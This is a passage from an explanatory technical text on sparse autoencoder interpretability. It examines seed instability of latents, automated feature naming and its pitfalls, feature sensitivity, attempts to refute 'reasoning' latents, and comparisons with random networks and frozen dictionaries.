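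The training text also affects which features a latent mixes together. In the restaurant example, 40% of the reviews praised the food, 10% praised the service, and 10% did both. If only 2% had praised both, with the other two figures unchanged, the best direction would satisfy tan 2θ = 0.04/0.3, and the latent's response to praise for the service would fall from 30% to 7% of its response to praise for the food. A latent can therefore pick up correlations in the training text, just as a probe picks up correlations in labelled data.

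There is less direct evidence on the choice of text. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and colleagues argued in 2025 that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model, and found that training SAEs on the model's own generated text made them more consistent between seeds. More text helped only up to a point in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, where the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

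Latents also transfer unreliably to new tasks. Korznikov and colleagues list this as a known limitation of SAEs, citing a 2025 case study of answerability by Heindrich and colleagues. *Feature Hedging* cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which simple linear probes detected concepts better than SAEs did, on both familiar and new kinds of data, even with very few training examples. A researcher who wants to use a latent on medical notes should include such notes in the SAE's training text, then test the latent on other notes, ideally from a different source.

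### Keeping the latents that recur

The most direct remedy for seed dependence is to train several SAEs with different seeds and trust only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also used recurring latents to initialize a new SAE. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, estimated how often each remaining latent recurs, and kept the 16,384 that recur most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. But the training also made some of the latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

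Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* presents a classifier that uses a single run to predict which latents are stable. At k = 64, it had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.606 for a prediction based only on how often each latent fires.

Other researchers try to make SAEs more consistent from the start. Gerasimov and colleagues mention designs that tie latents to examples in the data, order the latents, or assign them target firing frequencies. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises the SAE's weights.

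Song and colleagues want every SAE paper to report consistency. Their measure pairs up the latents of two runs and averages the absolute cosines:

PW-MCC = average of |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)| over the best one-to-one pairing

TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents. This may be compatible with the figures of 30% and 42% of latents shared. If 60% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the other 40% had 0.53, the average would also be 0.80. Reporting the share of latents above a threshold alongside the average is more informative. Using the absolute value is also questionable because it counts opposite directions as a match. A latent's activation is never negative, so two latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite ways.

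Similar directions may also have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies the image model DINOv2, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high cosine and how many pass a test on the network's output. A larger share passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

### Latents that recur and are still wrong

A latent can recur in every run and still be wrong, because recurrence only shows that it doesn't depend on the random seed. In the restaurant example, the error has a single minimum, so every run would learn the same mixture of food and service. When L0 is too low, training moves away from the true features wherever it starts. Absorption also lowers the training loss for any seed. If all the runs use the same text, as in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues, they will all reflect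 its quirks, just as Noël's directions for evaluation awareness reflected the wording of their prompts.

It would therefore be better to vary more than the seed. A latent that also recurs at another width, at a higher L0 and on text from another source is less likely to be a product of hedging, a low L0 or quirks of the text. A latent that appears at only one width may still be real, though, because wider dictionaries often split a general feature into more specific ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", and both are usable.

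Given this instability, Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a unique and complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues object that without consistency, researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch and can't easily replicate each other's findings.

Both positions are reasonable, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. Someone looking for a direction that makes a model more polite needs only one that works, and can test it directly, even if another seed would have found a different one. But differences between seeds matter a great deal for claims about what a model lacks. Suppose an auditor searches one SAE for Llama 3 8B, finds no latent for deception, and concludes that the model doesn't represent it. If two seeds share only 30% of their latents, an SAE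 trained with another seed might well contain one. Even a search of many SAEs could miss a feature that is rare in the training text or absorbed into other latents.

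## Naming a feature and trying to refute the name

Large SAEs have too many latents for people to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for this. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 passages of 32 tokens with the activating tokens highlighted, and asked it to describe the pattern. A language model then used the description to predict where the latent fires in other passages. The description's auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual activity.

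The prediction can take several forms. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. In detection, the scorer decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. Running both detection and fuzzing is useful because a description that gets the token right but misses the context tends to score better on fuzzing.

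### One neuron, several meanings

The passages that activate a unit most strongly can be badly misleading, even though they are the obvious ones to read first. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at neuron 221 in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about what particular songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each set has a clear theme, so a researcher who read only one of them would have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

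To see how common this is, the team collected the top ten sentences for 25 random neurons and for 33 random directions, and mixed in 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not how the team had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Because the annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, a clear pattern in the top sentences is very weak evidence that a direction is special to the network.

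Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. One is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region for each collection. A linear classifier could distinguish the collections with high accuracy.

Another cause is that similar sentences cluster together within a region. The sentences farthest along a direction often come from one cluster and share its theme, even if the theme doesn't become steadily more common along that direction. As evidence, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026, versus 0.010 when they had not). The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, so clustering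 may explain less of the illusion than they suggest.

The third cause is the annotators. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

BERT does have some directions whose meaning holds across collections. The team split each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, compared with about 0.5% expected if the results in the four collections were unrelated. A neuron's top ten sentences don't show whether it is one of these, so the team recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

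The choice of text also determines which latents researchers can name. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in a wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired in their 10 million tokens. When they used text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

### Better examples and harder tests

Reading only the strongest examples can mislead within a single collection too. Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens. Its 500 strongest activations are on song titles, and the other 9,500 are on all other kinds of quoted phrases. The top 40 examples will all be song titles, but the name "song titles" will be wrong for 95% of the tokens the latent fires on.

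The remedy is to include weaker activations, but this can make descriptions too vague. When Paulo and colleagues used only the top examples, the descriptions were concise and specific but missed much of what the latents responded to. When they sampled evenly from ten bands of activation strength, some descriptions became too broad to mean much. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten of the strongest plus five from each quarter of the range, which seems better because it shows the explainer both what the latent responds to most and what else activates it. That paper also uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, and has two language models test each other's descriptions.

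The score also depends on the passages that do not activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of plausible names that turned out to be wrong. Neuronpedia, a public library of latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. It responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent was described as "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Testing on random passages would probably have shown that the second name was wrong, because most passages contain such verbs, but it could easily have missed the error in the first, because random passages are rarely about web development.

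Testing on equal numbers of activating and random passages also makes a description look more precise than it is. Suppose a scorer using the description recognises 90% of the activating passages and rejects 95% of the others. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 92.5%, but if the latent fires on only one passage in a thousand, fewer than 2% of the passages the scorer accepts in ordinary text will activate the latent.

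Near-miss negatives are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find such sentences, because they are better than random ones at refuting descriptions that are too broad. *Massive Activations* uses passages that activate a different latent with a similar direction. If a near miss fits the description perfectly, however, the name may not be wrong, because a more specific latent may have absorbed that case, as the "short" latent did for words starting with S.

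Another option is to name the feature without using examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a latent's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe it. This removes the bias from choosing examples, but the description still needs the same tests. Images that researchers synthesise to show what activates a unit can also mislead.

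### Scoring without reading the description

The scoring passages can also reveal the correct answer without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random GPT-2 latents. The activating passages were 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak was on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had scored the descriptions.

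Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and the rule's accuracy of 0.979 depends on a guess about a random seed. When Chen instead placed the marks in the non-activating passages at random, the accuracy was 0.880. A simpler rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969 without depending on the seed.

In the few passages where the position of the mark and the right answer disagreed (16 per scorer), the language models rarely followed the position, so they don't appear to have relied on it. Scorers trained on such passages are a bigger concern. A small one lost 63% of its score on windows cut at random positions, and a version trained without any descriptions still reached 83% of the original's score on held-out passages.

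A simple check is to shuffle the descriptions among the latents and score them again. On randomly cut windows, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so its predictions must have depended on the descriptions. Shuffling can't show that the latents are worth describing, since auto-interpretability scores can be high even for networks with random weights.

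### Feature sensitivity

As absorption shows, a latent can fail to activate on passages that fit its description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it, including the ten that do so most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The prompt doesn't include a description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the measured sensitivity.

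The new passages might not have resembled the originals, so the team had people compare them without knowing where the passages came from. Raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the latents rather than the generated passages.

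The team ran the test on an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. The paper describes this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6%, and some of those may be due to chance. With ten passages per latent, about 44 would score 0.5 or less even if every latent's true sensitivity were 0.8. Fewer than one would score 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain the 23.

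The 6% figure could also be too low for the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents they sampled because these fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened. They also found that in seven types of SAE, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider, as expected if absorption is partly responsible.

### The number of active latents

In TopK SAEs, the number of active latents seems to matter more for sensitivity than width does. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity with paraphrases. They took texts that activate a latent, had GPT-4o reword them, and checked whether the latent still fired. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k, using three seeds for each. These are the average sensitivities of rare latents, meaning those that fire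 on 0.5% to 5% of activations:

| Setting varied | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Reconstruction improved as k rose, so someone choosing k by reconstruction error would have picked the least sensitive SAEs. The widths here are far smaller than those in Tian and colleagues' main test, so the flat second row doesn't contradict their result.

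The cause is TopK's cutoff, which falls among latents with nearly equal encoder scores as k grows. The gap between the last latent selected and the first one rejected was below 0.01 for 10% of texts at k = 32 and 54% at k = 128. A paraphrase that barely changes the scores can then change which latents are selected. For example, a rare latent ranked 128th, the last place selected, on a sentence about the band BIGBANG, and fell to 155th when the sentence was reworded. Among active latents, those closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those farthest above it in 0.6%.

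The last figure suggests that much of the loss comes from counting every positive activation as firing. Ignoring activations near the cutoff would probably give much higher sensitivity. *Sparse but Wrong* gives good reasons to avoid a low L0, so training with a fairly high k and then ignoring the weakest activations might avoid both problems, though this would need testing.

Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on the activations of single tokens, but ran it on one vector per text, the average of up to 64 tokens' activations. The network never computes this average, so the exact sensitivities may not apply to ordinary use.

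Their proposed repair, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a term to the training objective. For each latent i that is active on a text, it adds the penalty

max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

where x′ is the paraphrase, aᵢ(x′) is the latent's score on it, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero if the latent beats those competitors by at least γ. Widening the gap at the cutoff for all texts had been a failure: reconstruction error quadrupled and sensitivity fell. The targeted penalty left reconstruction almost unchanged.

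On new texts, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. The texts used to choose the settings overstated the gain, at 12.3 points. On the original validation texts, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 1.7 points and Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8. Qwen had the most crowded cutoff of the three models, at 74% of texts, but its sensitivity was already 0.929 before the repair, so a crowded cutoff doesn't reliably mean low sensitivity in another model.

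Higher sensitivity, meaning that a latent fires on more paraphrases, isn't always better. A latent for the word "Hates" should stop firing when a paraphrase removes the word, and training it to keep firing would make it harder to name.

### Trying to refute "reasoning" latents

Names for abilities, such as reasoning or planning, are especially easy to get wrong because an ability tends to come with a style of writing. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) names one latent "Reasoning Monitor". When the researchers suppressed this and other prominent latents, the model used much less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in the usual box. They conclude that the same latents drive both reasoning and formatting. But the latents could instead track only the layout of written solutions. Testing this requires texts that contain reasoning without the style or the style without reasoning.

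*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a procedure for this. It starts the way many papers do, by comparing 1,000 texts that contain written reasoning with 1,000 ordinary ones, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning comes either from s1K, a set of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, or from General Inquiry, a broader set of questions and answers. For each latent, the team took the highest activation in every text and calculated the standardised difference

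d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on ordinary texts) / standard deviation

It kept the 100 latents with the largest d, after applying a Bonferroni correction and some minimum requirements. Their average d was mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, so they separate the two kinds of text fairly well.

The second step tests whether a few words are enough to activate them. For each latent, the team found the tokens on which it fires most strongly, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. It tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting common pairs. It then calculated d again, this time between 500 ordinary texts with the insertion and 500 without, and classified the latent by whichever method had the largest effect. A d of at least 0.8 made the latent "token-driven", 0.5 to 0.8 "partially" so, and 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly" so. The rest were "context-dependent".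 These are five of the results, as numbers of latents out of 100:

| Model and reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, s1K | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, s1K | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

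The paper covers 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. Its headline result is that 45% to 90% of the latents responded to inserted tokens, which matches the range for the 14 main configurations. The range for the supplementary ones is 43% to 96%.

In the third step, the team looked for counterexamples for the latents that survived the second step. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a latent's strongest examples and had it guess what the latent detects. Gemini then tried to write two kinds of counterexample. A false positive contains no reasoning but activates the latent to more than half of its maximum activation on the reasoning texts. A false negative is a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning but brings the activation below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three of each.

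One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic problems. It also fired on "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." It did not fire on a paraphrase that divided 17 candies between two children and concluded "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind". Gemini labeled the latent a detector of first-person planning language on any subject. The team examined 248 context-dependent latents this way in the main configurations and found no reasoning features among them, nor did it find any in the supplementary configurations.

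### Why sparsity can favour a cue

The same paper offers a mathematical reason why SAEs might find the style and miss the reasoning. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is

h = a·v₀ + b·g

Here v₀ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has strength a. The vector g is the content, which differs from text to text. It spreads over n other directions, and its components along them are independent normal variables with variance 1/n, so the content's average squared length is b². The dictionary consists of exactly these n + 1 directions, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1.

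With the penalty λ‖z‖₁, the best code moves each component towards zero by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. The cue loses only λ/2. A typical content component has a size of b/√n, so when n is large, nearly all of them fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem states that the average squared length of the content that survives is at most

b² × √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−u²/2), where u = λ√n / (2b)

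For example, suppose a = b = 1, n = 100 and λ = 0.4. The cue's activation is 0.8, so the code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. For the content, u = 2 and the bound on the share kept is 5.4%, while the exact share is about 1.2%. The SAE's latents therefore represent almost only the cue, although the cue and the content were equally large in the activation.

A second theorem bounds the share of the content that survives under TopK. With K active latents and n content directions, that share is at most (K/n)(2 ln 2n + 2), which is less than 9% when K = 5 and n = 1,000.

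The assumptions are strong, and the paper calls its analysis stylized. The dictionary is fixed in advance, so the theorems don't cover what training would learn. The most important assumption is that every text uses all the content directions a little. If each text instead used just one of the 100 directions, at full strength, the content would vary as much from text to text, but the code would keep 64% of it, the same as for the cue, and each kind of content would have its own latent. Sparsity therefore works against content that is spread thinly over many directions, and varied content isn't necessarily spread that way. Whether reasoning is spread this thinly is an empirical question.

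### How much the failed names prove

The share of latents counted as "driven by tokens" depends heavily on the minimum effect size (d) required. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with the insertion has a higher activation than one without it 56% of the time, barely above chance. Requiring a d of at least 0.8 reduces the range in the main configurations from 45–90% to 23–66%.

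Classifying each latent by the most effective of eight insertions also raises the count. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a latent that doesn't respond to tokens would rarely reach 0.2, even in eight attempts. But a latent with a true d of 0.15 for every method would reach 0.2 about 21% of the time with one method and up to 86% with the best of eight. The inflation therefore mostly affects the "weakly" token-driven group. Choosing one method on half the texts and measuring its effect on the other half would remove this inflation.

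A latent that responds to particular words isn't always faulty. A latent for praise of food should fire when someone inserts "delicious" into a paragraph about tax law. Firing in the injection test counts against a name only when the named concept, such as reasoning, is supposed to be more than its vocabulary.

The counterexample search is also strict. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of text, a latent that responded correctly to 90% of them would still usually produce three errors of each kind. Few features of any sort might survive that. The procedure would be more convincing with a positive control, such as checking how many latents for a particular language or a famous person pass. However, the median search took only two rounds, which means three errors of each kind appeared within ten attempts at each, so these latents were not failing only on rare exceptions.

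Some of the false positives are debatable. Working out which tyre looks low and checking the recommended pressure is a mundane kind of reasoning. As with the lie detectors, part of the result depends on a definition the researcher has to settle beforehand.

The way the team chose its candidates limits the conclusion more than the strictness does. Worked solutions differ from ordinary web text in vocabulary, tone and layout, so the comparison favours latents that track any of these. A latent for reasoning that also fired on the arguments in ordinary web text would have ranked lower and might never have been tested. The two sets of reasoning texts also led to very different candidates. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents were the same for both, a dependence on the dataset like that of BERT's neuron 221. The models were also reading other systems' solutions, 64 tokens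 at a time, so the method could easily miss a latent that is active only while a model works on a problem itself.

Finally, an ability doesn't need to have its own latent. The paper acknowledges that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that a latent could respond to both a cue and some of the reasoning. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) provides some evidence that activations contain information about reasoning. It trained probes to identify which of eight reasoning operations a model was carrying out, and they did better than text-only classifiers. Among passages with similar wording, the activations still tended to group by operation, although the confidence interval excluded zero for only five of the eight. The fact that no latent survived is therefore good evidence against calling any of the tested latents a "reasoning feature", but much weaker evidence that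 these models don't represent reasoning.

Refuting a name usually leads to a better one. "First-person planning language" describes the latent in Gemma 3 4B more accurately than "reasoning" does, and someone studying how models imitate a style might find it useful. But Gemini wrote that description after seeing the counterexamples, so it fits them by construction. It needs to be tested on new texts, including plans written in the third person and first-person sentences that contain no planning.

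## Comparing the result with networks and dictionaries that have learned little

A method's score is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if there were nothing to find. For the dead salmon, that figure came from probability theory. For a neural network, researchers can measure it by destroying the structure the method is supposed to detect, for instance by giving the network random weights, and repeating the whole analysis. Statisticians call the altered system a null model. If the method reports equally convincing features for the null model, the original score is no evidence of the structure they destroyed.

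Control tasks apply this idea to a probe's labels and leave the network unchanged. Other null models alter the network or the dictionary researchers use to explain it.

### Saliency maps and an edge detector

Interpretability researchers first applied the idea to attribution maps, which image researchers call saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noted that some of these maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network. People had been judging the maps by eye, and a map that traces a bird's outline looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

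The team proposed two tests. One replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputes the map at each step. The other trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The team trained this network until it had memorised the labels of more than 95% of its training images, but it can only guess on new images. A map that barely changes in either test can't explain what the network learned.

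The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers the team randomised.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by the size of their contribution also stayed similar, but the signs were scrambled, so the signed rankings became uncorrelated with the originals almost immediately. Multiplying by the input explains much of the similarity. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any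 gradient is also zero, and the map shows the shape of the digit whatever the network computes.

Whether a method passes the comparison with a random network can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, where only one determined the label. The maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and looked clearly different for a random one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and an edge detector highlight much the same pixels, so the maps for trained and random networks can differ only slightly. A null model is therefore useful only on data where learning should change the result.

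### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave SAEs the same kind of check. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", with the weights it had before any training
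- a model with every weight matrix, including the embeddings, replaced by normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every token a fresh random vector each time it occurs, so that no word has a consistent embedding

The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 64 latents per activation dimension, of which 32 latents in total were active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random latents from each SAE and then took the fuzzing test using its descriptions.

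In the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions, but often far lower for the noise control. Training on ten times as much text gave similar results in the cases the team checked, as did using other dictionary widths and a k of 16 on Pythia-160M.

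The noise control had all of the trained weights and still scored worst, so the scores seem to depend mostly on each word having a consistent vector. A random network also provides this, because the same word always enters as the same vector and each layer adds its output to its input, so much of the vector remains in later layers. An SAE can therefore give the word "bank" its own latent, which a language model will describe accurately.

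Heap and colleagues looked for this directly with a measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to. For each latent, they took the passages that activate it most and computed the share p(v) of its total activation that falls on each token v. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

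Token entropy separated the trained networks from the random ones where the auto-interpretability score often did not. But the noise control's latents also had high entropy, because no token had a consistent vector for a latent to respond to, so high entropy is encouraging only when the description also predicts well. Low entropy isn't a defect either. When Gerasimov and colleagues computed the entropy of latents in a trained GPT-2, those that recurred in nearly every training run included ones for single words and tight groups of synonyms.

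How often latents recur across training seeds also distinguishes a trained network from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, with the same settings they used for the trained model. The trained model's SAEs kept a large set of stable latents over a wide range of matching thresholds. On the random model, the stable share collapsed and most latents appeared in almost no other run, although their descriptions could still score highly.

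This is slightly surprising if random networks mainly pass on the identity of each word, because common words should then get the same latent in every run. Dictionary size may partly explain it. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so many tokens had to share latents, and the seed could affect how they were grouped.

### Earlier tests that trained networks passed

Two earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones.

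The one-layer result is consistent with the Pythia results, because the random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific in larger dictionaries, which makes them easier to describe. With 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, about five for every token. That is enough to have a separate latent for each token, so a network that only passes tokens along can score very well.

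Heap and colleagues point to a difference between text and chess data. Most words are rare, and each has its own meaning, so a method that looks for rarely active directions in text will find meaningful ones even if the network has learned nothing. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single move in the record of a game corresponds to it, so a network has to compute it from the position. If this explanation is right, random networks will do well wherever the input already comes in meaningful pieces, and a trained network can do better only on concepts that combine several of them.

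### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A researcher can keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE instead. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines for Gemma 2 2B. The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, so training can change only which inputs make each latent fire. The Frozen Encoder keeps the random vectors that determine what each latent responds to, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the directions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions move but pulls a direction back whenever its cosine similarity with its starting value drops below 0.8.

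According to the paper's summary, these baselines match fully trained SAEs on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then measures how well a classifier using only that latent detects the concept. Causal editing tests whether swapping some latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, after the researchers copy latents from "Tokyo" into "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

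No single baseline achieved all of these scores. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12, using the starting directions that the team chose for each baseline:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
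| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which was poor at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which was worse at probing. Taking the best baseline for each metric is fair for showing that a good score on any single metric doesn't prove learning, since one counterexample per metric is enough. Doing so would be misleading as evidence that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one.

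The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5, the expected score for an edit that changes nothing, since such an edit fails completely at the intended change but preserves everything else. Measured this way, the fully trained SAE gains 0.22 and the Frozen Decoder only 0.05. The trained SAE scored 0.512 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.533 on Llama 3 8B. One baseline on Llama failed to train, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet still scored 0.485 on editing. The gaps in those two settings are narrow mostly because no SAE did much better than an edit that changes nothing.

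Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between trained and frozen SAEs were significant. In 30 comparisons on each measure, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for editing. At the 5% level, about one or two of 30 would reach significance by chance. With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two are equal. For most of these results, it would be more accurate to say that frozen SAEs come close to trained ones than that they match them.

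Trained encoders could explain the high auto-interpretability scores more simply than random features that happen to be meaningful. The score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both baselines with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so their latents can learn sensible firing patterns even if their decoder directions are odd. In the Frozen Encoder baseline, where the firing patterns are random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Even those scores need not reflect anything the SAE has learned, because the texts farthest along a random direction often share a theme, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT.

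### How random is a nearly frozen direction?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most successful baseline on reconstruction and editing, and the case against SAEs depends heavily on calling it nearly random. Two lines of algebra show how much it can learn. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Then

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

also has length 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with u is 0.6. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. A latent that moves to the limit can therefore align with a chosen feature about 30 times as closely as chance would give, and training determines 36% of its squared length.

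The SAE can match a feature slightly better by using the latent that starts closest to it. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving that latent as far towards the feature as the constraint permits raises the cosine to about 0.67, just below the threshold of 0.7 usually used to match latents between seeds.

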